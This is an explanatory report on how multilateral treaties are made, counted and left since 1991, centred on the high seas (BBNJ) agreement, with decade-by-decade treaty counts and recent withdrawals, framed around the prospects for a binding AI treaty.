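# Multilateral treaty-making since 1991 and the prospects for a binding AI treaty

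## How a multilateral treaty is made

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement between three or more states, or international organisations, that binds them under international law. States use such treaties for matters that no two of them can settle alone, such as diplomatic immunity, the ozone layer and the spread of nuclear weapons. Many are open to every state, and a few include nearly every state. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 193 parties to the 1961 convention on diplomatic relations and 197 to the 1994 convention on desertification.

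Since the Cold War ended in 1991, states have kept proposing multilateral treaties but have adopted fewer new ones, and the largest powers often stay outside. Anyone who wants a binding treaty on artificial intelligence now faces the same difficulty. Its seriousness depends a good deal on procedure, because a treaty passes through several stages and a reluctant government has different powers at each.

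A bilateral treaty, such as an arms-reduction treaty between Washington and Moscow, needs both parties to agree. A multilateral treaty can often go ahead without the states that refuse to join, but its rules may then not bind the countries that matter most.

A treaty and a non-binding declaration can look alike on the page. *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making* (Kravik, 2021) compares two texts from 2007, a convention on removing shipwrecks and a set of UN guidelines on space debris. Both deal with similar questions, including liability and insurance, but only the shipwreck convention creates legal duties. A government that ignores the debris guidelines may annoy other governments, but it has not broken a treaty. Lawyers call such declarations, guidelines and principles non-binding instruments, or soft law. Titles are a poor guide, since "convention", "covenant" and "agreement"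 can all denote a treaty. A protocol is usually a separate treaty attached to an existing one, and states have to join it separately. For example, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals is attached to a 1985 convention.

### Proposal and mandate

Any government can propose a treaty, and in practice a UN expert body or a charity backed by a government can too. But little follows until a body of states adopts a mandate, the decision that opens negotiations and sets what they may produce.

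A body's decision rule determines who can block a mandate. Many bodies work by consensus, which means a text passes only if no state formally objects, so one determined government can block it. From 2012 to 2015 Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross consulted governments on stronger rules for detention in civil wars and for compliance with the laws of war. Many states were open to binding rules, but Russia, the United States, India, Pakistan, Iran and Israel were firmly against them, as Kravik recounts. The next Red Cross conference limited further work to non-binding results, and that work produced nothing. A body that votes can override such opposition. In 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to open talks on a cybercrime treaty, a Russian initiative.

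The 2023 agreement on marine life in the high seas spent more than a decade at this stage. It is usually called BBNJ, short for "biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction", or, in newspapers, the High Seas Treaty. It applies to the waters and seabed that belong to no country, about half of the Earth's surface. The General Assembly set up a working group on the subject in 2004, and the group first met in 2006.

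The states that wanted a treaty had different aims. According to *Four Treaties in One* (Bodansky, 2024), the European Union, Australia and New Zealand wanted protected areas and environmental impact assessments. Developing countries wanted training, technology and a share of the benefits from marine genetic resources (the genetic material of sea organisms, which companies may turn into drugs and other products). In 2011 the working group combined genetic resources, protected areas and similar tools, impact assessments, and the transfer of skills and technology into one package. Bodansky judges that agreement was possible only because these four topics were combined. That seems right, since poorer countries would have gained little from a treaty on protected areas alone, and few rich countries would have supported one only on sharing benefits.

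The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and Iceland resisted any new treaty. They held that existing agreements already covered the problem, and that a new one might weaken the freedom of the high seas and the regional bodies that manage fisheries. Some governments also blamed poor implementation of existing treaties, which they said another treaty would not fix. This was a serious argument, but the French policy institute IDDRI (2018) also notes suggestions that economic and strategic interests played a part. Because the working group decided by consensus, its 2011 recommendations went no further than the "possible development" of a multilateral agreement.

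A deadline moved the talks forward. At the Rio de Janeiro summit of 2012, governments promised a decision on an "international instrument" before the end of the General Assembly's 2014–2015 session. That phrase allowed for a non-binding text, and the United States, Russia and Japan tried to keep that option open. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 January 2015* (2015) records that the United States and Russia still could not accept a negotiating conference on the next-to-last day of the group's final meeting. The next day, the group recommended by consensus "an international legally binding instrument".

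The terms of that recommendation, which Kohona and Lijnzaad (2015), in *Letter dated 13 February 2015 from the Co-Chairs*, passed to the General Assembly, show what the reluctant states obtained:

- A preparatory committee would meet first, and the Assembly would decide on a conference only after it had reported.
- The process "should not undermine" existing treaties and bodies.
- Neither taking part nor the outcome would change the legal position of states outside the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the 1982 treaty under which the new agreement would stand. The United States is one of those states, though Venezuela had pressed the point hardest.
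- A reference to a "legal gap", on which developing countries had insisted the day before, had gone.

Some governments also changed their minds. Norway doubted the need for a treaty in the early meetings, but by 2015 it saw one as a way to strengthen regional bodies. Canada came to think that a treaty could help existing organisations consult and coordinate. By November 2017, Norway, Canada and Japan were sponsoring the draft resolution to open a conference, the UN General Assembly's *International legally binding instrument under the United Nations Convention* (2017). The United States complained that the preparatory committee had failed to produce elements of a text on which everyone agreed, and said it could not support the resolution. IDDRI found, however, that no state ultimately tried to block a conference. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December 2017.

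### Negotiation and adoption

The mandate required the conference to make every effort to reach consensus, but allowed it to decide by a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting if that failed. A single government could therefore slow the BBNJ talks but no longer veto the result, as it could have done in the 2015 working group.

The greater danger was that the talks would run out of time. The conference president, Rena Lee of Singapore, had no authority at first to write a draft. Lee circulated a list of questions at the first session, in September 2018, and a set of options at the second. Delegates did not see treaty language until the third, in August 2019. Then the pandemic halted formal talks for two years. The mandate had provided for four sessions, to end by mid-2020, so the General Assembly had to authorise a fifth. That session ran out of time in August 2022 and resumed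 the following February. Bodansky describes delegates flying home from that last round without knowing whether there would be a treaty. Lee got the deal on 4 March 2023, after some 36 hours of continuous negotiation.

Negotiators reached agreement partly by leaving some questions open. Developing countries wanted the treaty to treat genetic resources as the "common heritage of humankind", which all states may share, while developed countries invoked the freedom of the high seas. The text lists both principles without choosing between them. It leaves many other details to the conference of the parties, the regular meeting of a treaty's members, which can develop its rules. The five resisting states had worried about the authority of existing bodies, and Bodansky concludes that those who wanted to preserve it mostly prevailed.

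Negotiating states fix the final text of a treaty by adopting it. They adopted the BBNJ agreement by consensus on 19 June 2023, after lawyers and translators had reviewed it. Russia criticised the agreement at length and distanced itself from the decision, but did not demand a vote. Its delegate explained that this was out of respect for the many developing countries that wanted the treaty. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 19–20 June 2023* (2023) adds that a footnote in the conference report records the Russian statement. Russia would have needed the support of more than a third of the states voting to defeat the text, and nothing suggests that it had this.

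### Signature, ratification and entry into force

Adoption binds nobody. From here on each government decides for itself, and can keep only its own country out.

A state first signs the treaty to declare that it intends to join. Under general treaty law, a signatory should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it is not yet bound by the duties in the text. The BBNJ agreement was open for signature from 20 September 2023 to 20 September 2025, and 145 states and organisations signed it.

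Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound. The legislature, the executive or both must first approve the treaty, depending on the country's constitution. The government must then send a document of consent, called the instrument of ratification, to the depositary. The depositary keeps the original treaty and records which states have joined or left. For BBNJ, as for many open treaties, this is the UN Secretary-General. Commonwealth Secretariat (2025) guidance warns governments that domestic approval is not enough unless they also send the instrument. States that missed the period for signature can still join by accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

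Years can pass between signing a treaty and ratifying it. Nigeria signed the high seas treaty in May 2024 and deposited its ratification in late November 2026. "Now we are a party, not just a signatory", an official said in allAfrica's *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN* (2026). South Africa signed in June 2025 but has not ratified. Walters (2026), in *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas*, expects it to have no vote when the parties first meet.

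Ratification is the hardest stage in the United States. A treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 of 100 senators can keep the country out of an agreement its president has signed. Several presidents have sought the Senate's consent to the Law of the Sea Convention, but none has obtained it. The United States signed the BBNJ agreement in September 2023 but has not ratified it. It could legally do so without joining the Law of the Sea Convention, the agreement's parent treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *The Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction (BBNJ) Agreement (or High Seas Treaty)* points out that the country belongs to a related 1995 agreement on fish stocks.

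A treaty starts to bind its parties, and only them, when it enters into force, on conditions set in its text. BBNJ required 60 ratifications and then a wait of 120 days. Morocco became the sixtieth state to ratify on 19 September 2025, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), and the agreement took effect on 17 January 2026. IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* reports 83 parties on that day. High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026), from a coalition that campaigns for the agreement, reports the hundredth on 23 September, in a week when Germany, Australia and Canada all joined. The total was above 100 in late November. *Governing the Unowned Ocean* notes that China and Japan are parties, so at least two of the five states that once resisted a treaty have now joined it. The first conference of the parties will open in New York on 11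 January 2027.

No single country could stop the BBNJ Agreement from taking effect, because it needed ratification by any 60 states. Negotiators can instead require particular states to ratify. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, which gives each of them a veto. By April 2026 it had 178 ratifications and was still not in force.

### Amendment and withdrawal

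Parties can change a treaty later, but an amendment usually binds only the states that accept it, so it needs its own round of ratifications. The Montreal Protocol's four amendments from the 1990s each have 197 parties, and its 2016 amendment, on the gases used in air conditioning and refrigeration, has 173. Amending a treaty can also split its members. In 2012 Russia, China and Iran led an attempt to revise the 1988 telecommunications regulations, but only 89 states signed the new version, and the two sets of rules have since operated side by side.

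To avoid repeating the whole procedure, negotiators often let the conference of the parties take some decisions itself. Under the BBNJ agreement, it can create marine protected areas, and if consensus fails, it can generally decide by a two-thirds vote. Opponents therefore lose the veto they would have if consensus were required. Russia objected to this, among other things, in 2023.

A state may also leave a treaty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules, a party may withdraw on the terms in the treaty's text. Where the text has none, withdrawal is lawful only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A party to BBNJ can leave without the other parties' consent by giving written notice to the Secretary-General, and its withdrawal takes effect after a year.

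### Why the comparison starts in 1991

For four decades before the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, a treaty on any major question of security needed terms acceptable to both Washington and Moscow. Afterwards it was reasonable to expect that agreement would come more easily, and for some years it did. States adopted the conventions on biodiversity and chemical weapons in 1992, the test ban in 1996, the ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and the statute of the International Criminal Court in 1998. Kravik dates the slowdown from about 2000, but a count that began then would miss these treaties. One that began much earlier than 1991 would mix Cold War politics with what followed. The two periods still overlap, since negotiators had worked on the chemical weapons ban for years before the Soviet collapse. The main Cold War treaties for comparison are the Antarctic Treaty (1959), the partial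 ban on nuclear tests (1963), the two UN covenants on human rights (1966), the Outer Space Treaty (1967), the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons (1968), the Biological Weapons Convention (1972), the Law of the Sea Convention (1982) and the Montreal Protocol (1987).

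## How many new treaties there have been since 1991

Most claims that treaty-making has slowed go back to a single count. *When Structures Become Shackles* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2014) counted the new multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General in each decade, excluding protocols, amendments and annexes to existing treaties. The totals were 36 for the 1950s, 35 for the 1960s, 36 for the 1970s, 34 for the 1980s, 37 for the 1990s and 20 for the 2000s.

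The totals before 2000 are remarkably steady. Neither the worst years of the Cold War nor its end moved them by more than a few treaties. The drop afterwards was gradual: 20 new treaties in the first half of the 1990s, 17 in the second half, then 12 and 9. (The last two figures add up to 21 instead of 20, probably because the periods share a boundary year.)

### Counts for the 1990s and 2000s

Other measures also fell, by different amounts. *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* (Buys, 2014) used a State Department database to count the multilateral treaties that the United States joined. Pauwelyn and colleagues also checked several national registers and the UN Treaty Series, where the UN publishes the treaties that its members register.

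| Measure | 1990s | 2000s | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General | 37 | 20 | 46% |
| Multilateral treaties joined by the United States | 105 | 62 | 41% |
| Multilateral entries in the UN Treaty Series | 406 | 262 | 35% |
| All instruments deposited with the Secretary-General, including protocols and amendments | 109 | 77 | 29% |
| Multilateral treaties in the French register, without European ones | 206 | 90 | 56% |
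| Multilateral treaties in the Dutch register | 619 | 587 | 5% |

Much of the spread comes from protocols and amendments. Subtracting new treaties from all deposited instruments leaves 72 protocols, amendments and annexes in the 1990s and 57 in the 2000s, a fall of only 21 per cent. States cut back far more on new treaties than on additions to old ones, which would make sense if existing treaties already covered many subjects.

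The UN Treaty Series is broader, since it includes treaties among a handful of states and treaties that other depositaries hold. But it undercounts recent treaties, because the UN registers a treaty only after it has taken effect between at least two parties. A revised African convention on nature conservation, for example, dates from 2003 but entered into force in 2016, so it was not yet in the series in 2014. The true fall is therefore probably smaller than 35 per cent. The Secretary-General's own list does not have this problem, because it includes treaties that are not yet in force.

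The American figure counts treaties by when the United States joined them, so a treaty from the 1980s that it ratified in 1995 counts towards the 1990s. The figure also includes agreements that create no general rules. Seven in the 1990s and nine in the 2000s concerned NATO, and most of the seven from the 1990s only admitted new members. Without the NATO agreements, the fall would be 46 per cent instead of 41.

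The national registers are harder to interpret. France and the Netherlands belong to many of the same organisations, so it is unlikely that one cut its treaty-making by more than half while the other hardly changed. The French figure excludes European treaties, which may explain part of the gap, and record-keeping may explain more. Pauwelyn and colleagues warn that slow publication may distort the Belgian register, where the number of treaties fell by half. Every measure shows a fall, but its size depends heavily on which treaties are counted.

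### Two mistakes in the published figures

Kravik repeats the count of UN-deposited treaties but presents a figure per decade as a figure per year. He writes that the number was "never below 34 in any year" in the five decades before 2000, but in the original count 34 is the lowest figure for any decade. Thirty-four treaties a year for fifty years would make 1,700, whereas the whole UN collection held 507 instruments, including protocols and amendments, when Pauwelyn and colleagues wrote.

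The error matters because Kravik compares the figure with an average of fewer than two treaties a year since 2000. A reader would conclude that treaty-making had fallen by more than 90%. It actually fell from 3.7 new treaties a year in the 1990s to 2 a year in the 2000s. Kravik's case studies of failed negotiations do not depend on the number, but anyone who quotes it should correct it.

Pauwelyn and colleagues wrongly reported "not a single" new treaty in 2011, 2012 or 2013. The UN list has none from 2011, but it has one from 2012, the Food Assistance Convention, and three from 2013: the Arms Trade Treaty, the Minamata Convention on mercury and an agreement on inland cargo terminals in Asia. They may have gathered their data before the 2013 treaties were ready, though that would not explain why they missed the one from 2012. The reported gap made it look as if states had stopped making treaties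 altogether. In fact they made four in three years, which is still a low number by earlier standards.

### New treaties from 2010 to 2026

The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General* (2026) lists 42 new treaties from the 1990s, 26 from the 2000s, 14 from the 2010s and 5 from the start of 2020 to 30 April 2026. The pace since 2020 is about eight a decade. The list has no totals by decade, so these figures come from counting the numbered entries in each subject chapter by the date given. They leave out most protocols and amendments, which are lettered under the treaty they belong to.

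The rule has some odd results. It counts two protocols, from 1998 and 2003, because they have their own numbers. Without them, the totals for the 1990s and 2000s would be 41 and 25. More seriously, it omits the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, one of the most important treaties of the 2010s, which has a letter because it is listed under the 1992 climate convention. The totals are also higher than those Pauwelyn and colleagues found, at 42 against 37 for the 1990s and 26 against 20 for the 2000s, so the new figures cannot simply continue their series. Both counts show the same downward trend. The numbered entries fell by 38 per cent from the 1990s to the 2000s and by another 46 per cent in the 2010s.

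| Year | New treaty | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Central African convention on small arms | Weapons |
| 2010 | International Cocoa Agreement | Commodities |
| 2010 | Agreement on a think tank for landlocked developing countries | Development |
| 2012 | Food Assistance Convention | Commodities |
| 2013 | Arms Trade Treaty | Weapons |
| 2013 | Agreement on dry ports (inland cargo terminals) | Transport |
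| 2013 | Minamata Convention on Mercury | Environment |
| 2014 | Convention on transparency in arbitration between investors and states | Commercial law |
| 2015 | Agreement on olive oil and table olives | Commodities |
| 2016 | Agreement on paperless trade in Asia and the Pacific | Trade procedures |
| 2017 | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Weapons |
| 2018 | Escazú Agreement on environmental information and justice in Latin America and the Caribbean | Environment |
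| 2018 | Convention on settlement agreements from mediation | Commercial law |
| 2019 | Convention on border crossings by rail | Transport |
| 2022 | Convention on the judicial sale of ships | Commercial law |
| 2023 | High seas (BBNJ) agreement | Law of the sea |
| 2023 | Convention on contracts for carrying goods by rail | Transport |
| 2024 | Convention against Cybercrime | Crime |
| 2025 | Convention on Negotiable Cargo Documents | Commercial law |

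Most of these treaties are probably little known outside their fields. Twelve of the nineteen deal with commerce, transport, development or commodities, and at least three are regional. An AI treaty would have more in common with the other seven, which cover weapons, the environment, crime and the sea. Only two of those, the high seas agreement and the cybercrime convention, are from this decade.

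The newest entry, the cargo documents convention, shows how ordinary successful treaty-making can be. It covers papers that let a trader sell goods while they are still on a train or lorry, as bills of lading have long allowed for goods at sea. China launched the process at the UN in 2019, and the General Assembly adopted the text in December 2025. UN News' *UN deal delivers a smoother ride for global trade* (2025) reports that the convention needs only ten ratifications to take effect. The cybercrime convention needs 40. Seventy-two countries signed it on the day it opened for signature, according to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*.

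### Subjects that still produce treaties

Sorting the same numbered entries by subject shows that the decline has been very uneven.

| Subject | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s | 2020 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, transport, development and commodities | 17 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| Environment | 11 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Crime, including the International Criminal Court | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Weapons | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
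| Law of the sea | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Human rights | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 26 | 14 | 5 |

Governments made sixteen fewer new treaties in the 2000s than in the 1990s, and environmental treaties account for nine of the sixteen. But governments kept making environmental law. In the 1990s they created broad conventions on climate, biodiversity and desertification, and afterwards they did much of their work by adding to existing treaties: protocols on genetically modified organisms (2000) and genetic resources (2010), the Paris Agreement, and the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol. These additions are also binding, but the count of new treaties leaves them out.

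The International Environmental Agreements Database (IEADB), at the University of Oregon, classifies each text as bilateral or multilateral, as environmental or not, and as an agreement or something less. It lists protocols and amendments separately and includes regional treaties wherever the originals are kept. This broader coverage makes a large difference to the count. For example, the Secretary-General's list has no treaties on the Alps, while the IEADB has the Alpine convention of 1991 and ten protocols to it, eight of them from the 1990s.

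Environmental agreements slowed down even on a broad count. Pauwelyn and colleagues quote a calculation by the political scientists Abbott, Green and Keohane that the number of multilateral environmental agreements in force grew by 146 per cent in the 1990s but by only 36 per cent between 2002 and 2012. These percentages make the change look steeper than it was, because the 36 per cent applies to a much larger base. Suppose that 100 agreements were in force in 1990. Growth of 146 per cent would add 146 and bring the total to 246. Growth of 36 per cent on that total would then add about 89. So the number of additions fell by roughly 40 per cent, which is in line with the falls in the other measures, while the growth rate fell by three-quarters. (Agreements that took effect in 2000 and 2001 would raise the base and make the fall somewhat smaller.)

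The Secretary-General's list undercounts new treaties on the law of the sea. It shows none between 1998 and the high seas agreement of 2023. But Kravik, who thinks the law of the sea has escaped the general stagnation, names four from those years: the 2007 convention on shipwrecks, a 2009 agreement on inspecting foreign fishing vessels in port, a 2012 agreement on the safety of such vessels, and a 2018 agreement to prevent unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. The UN list omits all four because other depositaries hold them, so Kravik's claim is better supported than the table suggests.

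Governments still adopt treaties on health and crime, but at long intervals. The World Health Organization adopted its first treaty, on tobacco control, in 2003, and its members added a protocol on the illicit tobacco trade in 2012. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement, which was not on the UN list in April 2026. Governments adopted conventions on organised crime (2000), corruption (2003) and nuclear terrorism (2005), and the one on cybercrime followed 19 years later, in 2024.

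Other fields have gone longer without a new treaty. The newest treaty on outer space in the UN collection is the Moon agreement of December 1979, although private companies now do much of what only governments did then. The newest human rights conventions, on disability and enforced disappearance, date from December 2006, and only protocols have followed. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, used to supply drafts that became treaties, including the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Its last draft to become a treaty was the 2004 convention on the immunity of states from foreign courts.

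States have adopted four treaties on weapons since 2008, covering cluster munitions, small arms in Central Africa, the arms trade and nuclear weapons, though Kravik points out that the main military powers stayed away from the negotiations on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. They have adopted nothing comparable on the conduct of war itself. Most wars today are fought inside one country, but the written law mainly addresses wars between countries. Switzerland and the Red Cross tried to narrow that gap and failed. Kravik attributes such failures chiefly to rivalry between the great powers.

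Governments still agree on trade rules such as how to sell a ship or document a cargo, because common rules cut costs for everyone and few voters object. Treaties that open markets are much harder to agree on. In 2014, Pauwelyn and colleagues were already writing of "immobilism" at the World Trade Organization. Buys found that the United States joined 21 multilateral treaties on trade and commerce in the 1990s and three in the 2000s, while the number of terrorism treaties it joined rose from none to three. Of the sixteen subjects Buys examined, American participation declined in ten, stayed level in three and rose in three. Buys connects the shift to the attacks of September 2001, after which the US government put security first.

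### Whether the decline depends on the period

UN officials, unlike these scholars, have reported growth. The United Nations' *Review of the regulations to give effect to Article 102* (2017) reports that an average of more than 1,400 treaties were registered each year over the previous ten years, 10 per cent more than in the decade before. In 2021 the United Nations General Assembly again noted a "considerable increase".

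These totals give almost no information about multilateral treaties, because nearly all registered treaties are bilateral. For the 2000s, Pauwelyn and colleagues found 9,484 bilateral treaties in the UN Treaty Series and 262 multilateral ones, less than 3 per cent of the total. The totals also depend on which governments register their treaties. The United Nations' *Review of the regulations to give effect to Article 102* (2020) shows that the group of Western European and similar states submitted 61 per cent of the treaties registered from 2009 to 2019, and the African group 5 per cent. Many treaties in force are never registered, so a rise in registrations may partly reflect governments registering a larger share of their treaties.

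The American lawyer Joel Trachtman makes a better objection in *Reports of the Death of Treaty Are Premature* (2014). He argues that the supposed decline depends heavily on the period observed. Over ten, fifty or a hundred years, he writes, the trend is "upward and convex", meaning that treaty-making has grown at an increasing rate.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Trachtman means all kinds of treaties, including bilateral ones on investment and tax, as well as states' decisions to join existing treaties. By that measure, there is certainly more treaty law than before. The Secretary-General's collection, including protocols and amendments, grew from 507 instruments at the time of the 2014 count to more than 600 by September 2025, according to the United Nations. But the collection would keep growing even if states added fewer instruments each year. The number of new multilateral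 treaties stayed at about 35 a decade in the second half of the twentieth century, and 20 is low compared with any of those decades.

Trachtman's point is stronger, however, when commodity agreements are excluded. Agreements on cocoa, coffee, sugar and similar goods expire after some years, and governments replace them with new ones that take new numbers on the UN list. There were sixteen in the 1980s alone. Without the commodities chapter, the list has 37 numbered entries from the 1970s, 22 from the 1980s, 36 from the 1990s and 22 from the 2000s. A count that starts in 1990 shows a sharp decline by 2009, but starting in 1980 shows that this decline was a return to the earlier level after a burst of activity following the Cold War.

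On the evidence available in 2014, Trachtman had reason to be sceptical of a decline, though he allowed that a new trend might be starting. The case for a decline is now much stronger. The same count without commodities gives 11 new treaties for the 2010s, half the number in either the 1980s or the 2000s, and 5 from January 2020 to April 2026. It now shows a decline whether the comparison starts in the 1970s, 1980s or 1990s.

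## How far the treaties succeeded

A treaty can succeed in at least four ways. It can enter into force, attract many parties, include the states responsible for most of the activity it regulates (its coverage), or change what governments do (its effect). Entry into force and party numbers are easy to look up. Effect matters most but is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe how governments would have behaved without the treaty.

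The same treaty can do well on one measure and badly on another.

| Treaty | In force | Parties, 2026 | Coverage | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) | Since 1990 | 196 | Every UN member except the United States | Disputed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1992) | Since 1997 | 193 | Every UN member except Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but some attacks followed |
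| Test ban treaty (1996) | No | 178 consents | Most nuclear-armed states have signed, but several have not ratified | Very few tests since |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Since 2005 | 192 | Binding limits on about a quarter of world emissions, later under 15 per cent | Small |
| Landmine convention (1997) | Since 1999 | 161 | Not the United States, China or Russia | Members destroyed over 53 million mines |
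| Rome Statute (1998) | Since 2002 | About 125 | Not the United States, China or Russia | Some trials, but arrests depend on governments |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect, yet in the 25 years after its adoption in 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons. The treaty does not fully explain this restraint, since Washington and Moscow had both stopped testing before it was adopted.

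### Party numbers

The United Nations' list of treaties close to universal membership had 45 entries on 30 April 2026, ranging from the landmine convention, with 161 parties, to several treaties and amendments with 197. (Totals can exceed the UN's 193 member states because some treaties also admit the European Union and a few states outside the UN.) Twenty-three of the 45 date from after 1991, so treaties made since the Cold War can attract members.

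However, nearly all of those 23 come from the first fifteen years. The newest free-standing treaty on the list is the disability convention of 2006. Only the Paris Agreement and the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol are more recent, and both add to older treaties.

Having had less time to gain members only partly explains why recent treaties have fewer parties. The Chemical Weapons Convention passed 160 parties in 2004, twelve years after its adoption, but the Arms Trade Treaty, adopted in 2013, has still not reached that number.

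### Coverage and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol shows that the number of parties to a treaty can be a poor measure of its success. The protocol set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions only for industrialised countries, so China and India joined without any limits on theirs. The United States signed it in 1998 but never ratified it.

In the Kyoto Protocol's first period, from 2008 to 2012, its members produced more than four-fifths of world emissions, which is excellent coverage by the usual definition. But the protocol was meant to set binding limits, and the countries that had them produced only about a quarter of the world total.

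The Kyoto Protocol's targets covered a smaller share of world emissions in its second period, from 2013 to 2020, although the number of parties hardly changed. Canada left in December 2012, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties but accepted no new targets. The European Union and a few others accepted targets, but they produced less than 15 per cent of world emissions, with the exact share depending on the gases and year counted. The amendment that created the second period entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

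As a group, the countries with limits in the first period emitted far less than the protocol allowed. Much of the reduction in their emissions came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc in the early 1990s, before countries negotiated the protocol. Meanwhile, world emissions kept rising, mostly in countries without limits.

### The Rome Statute without three great powers

The Rome Statute created the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It opened for signature on 17 July 1998 and entered into force on 1 July 2002 (McLachlan 2019, *The assault on international adjudication and the limits of withdrawal*). The United States signed in 2000 but told the UN in 2002 that it would not join. Russia also signed in 2000 but renounced its signature in 2016, and China never signed.

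Citizens of a country that stays out of the treaty can still be prosecuted. The court can try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory, and states outside the treaty can accept the court's jurisdiction, as Ukraine did before it joined. On that basis the judges issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023. But the court has no police, and Mongolia, a member, did not arrest Putin when he visited in September 2024.

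Leaving does not fully protect them either. The Philippines withdrew in 2019, but the court kept jurisdiction over crimes allegedly committed while the country was a member. In March 2025 Philippine authorities arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to The Hague. The court's reach therefore depends at least as much on who governs the country where a suspect is as on which countries have joined.

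### Withdrawals from the weapons treaties

Five European states gave notice within two months that they were leaving the landmine convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did so on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). After the required six months, the Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December, as the mine-clearance charity MAG noted. Finland's took effect on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

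Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland all gave Russia as their reason for leaving the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines. The Baltic and Polish defence ministers announced their position in a joint statement on 18 March 2025. Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic states and Poland withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines* quotes them on "the unstable security environment characterized by Russian aggression". The Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* cites an assessment of the country's defence needs and says Finland still supports the convention's humanitarian aims. Poland intends to make mines and use them on its eastern border, according to Arab News' *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* (2026).

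Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the convention on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs. Its exit took effect on 6 March 2025, and the government again cited the threat from Russia. When Finland announced its plans a few weeks later, Amnesty International (2025) linked the two decisions and warned that they would put civilians at risk.

Ukraine could not follow the five states that left the landmine convention, because a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending its obligations, and the other parties replied in December that the treaty does not allow suspension. They could agree only to express "regret" about the five departures. New Zealand, speaking for itself and four Latin American states, called that too weak.

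The convention has had results despite these exits. Its members have destroyed more than 53 million mines, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Convention president on announcement of potential production and deployment of anti-personnel mines* (2026). It may also have restrained countries outside it. According to Abramson, the United States, which never joined, went decades without producing new landmines, used them only once in that time, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. That restraint was voluntary and proved easy to reverse. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that lets US forces use anti-personnel mines anywhere in the world.

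### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the UN. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) said they "no longer serve American interests" and worked against the country's security, prosperity or sovereignty.

Few of the 66 entries on the US withdrawal list are treaties. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists study groups, funds, a solar energy alliance and several offices of the UN Secretariat. It also lists the International Law Commission, whose drafts used to become treaties. Some entries, such as the UN University, have no member states, so a state cannot leave them.

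The most important entry is the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent of both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The order defines withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". But leaving the convention requires written notice to the Secretary-General and a year's wait. The United States had already followed that procedure for the Paris Agreement, giving notice in January 2025 and leaving a year later.

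### Whether exits are rising

The longest data series does not show a general retreat, despite these cases. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals from formal international organisations between 1914 and 2022. That is three or four a year, with no upward trend, although the number of organisations has grown. About half of the states later returned. The United States, for example, has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and is now due to leave a third time.

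Withdrawals have come in clusters. Germany, Italy, Japan and their allies left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization in the late 1930s, and the Soviet bloc left several UN agencies around 1950. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think exits now look more common than they are because the news media report threats and announcements as well as actual departures. By some calculations, governments do not carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to leave.

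Good Authority's *Good to know*, by the same two researchers, extends the series to 2026 and still finds no escalation over the past 10 to 15 years, but it treats the American announcement as exceptional. Six of the 66 bodies are formal organisations by the researchers' definition. The United States had previously left only 18 such organisations, and never more than two in a year.

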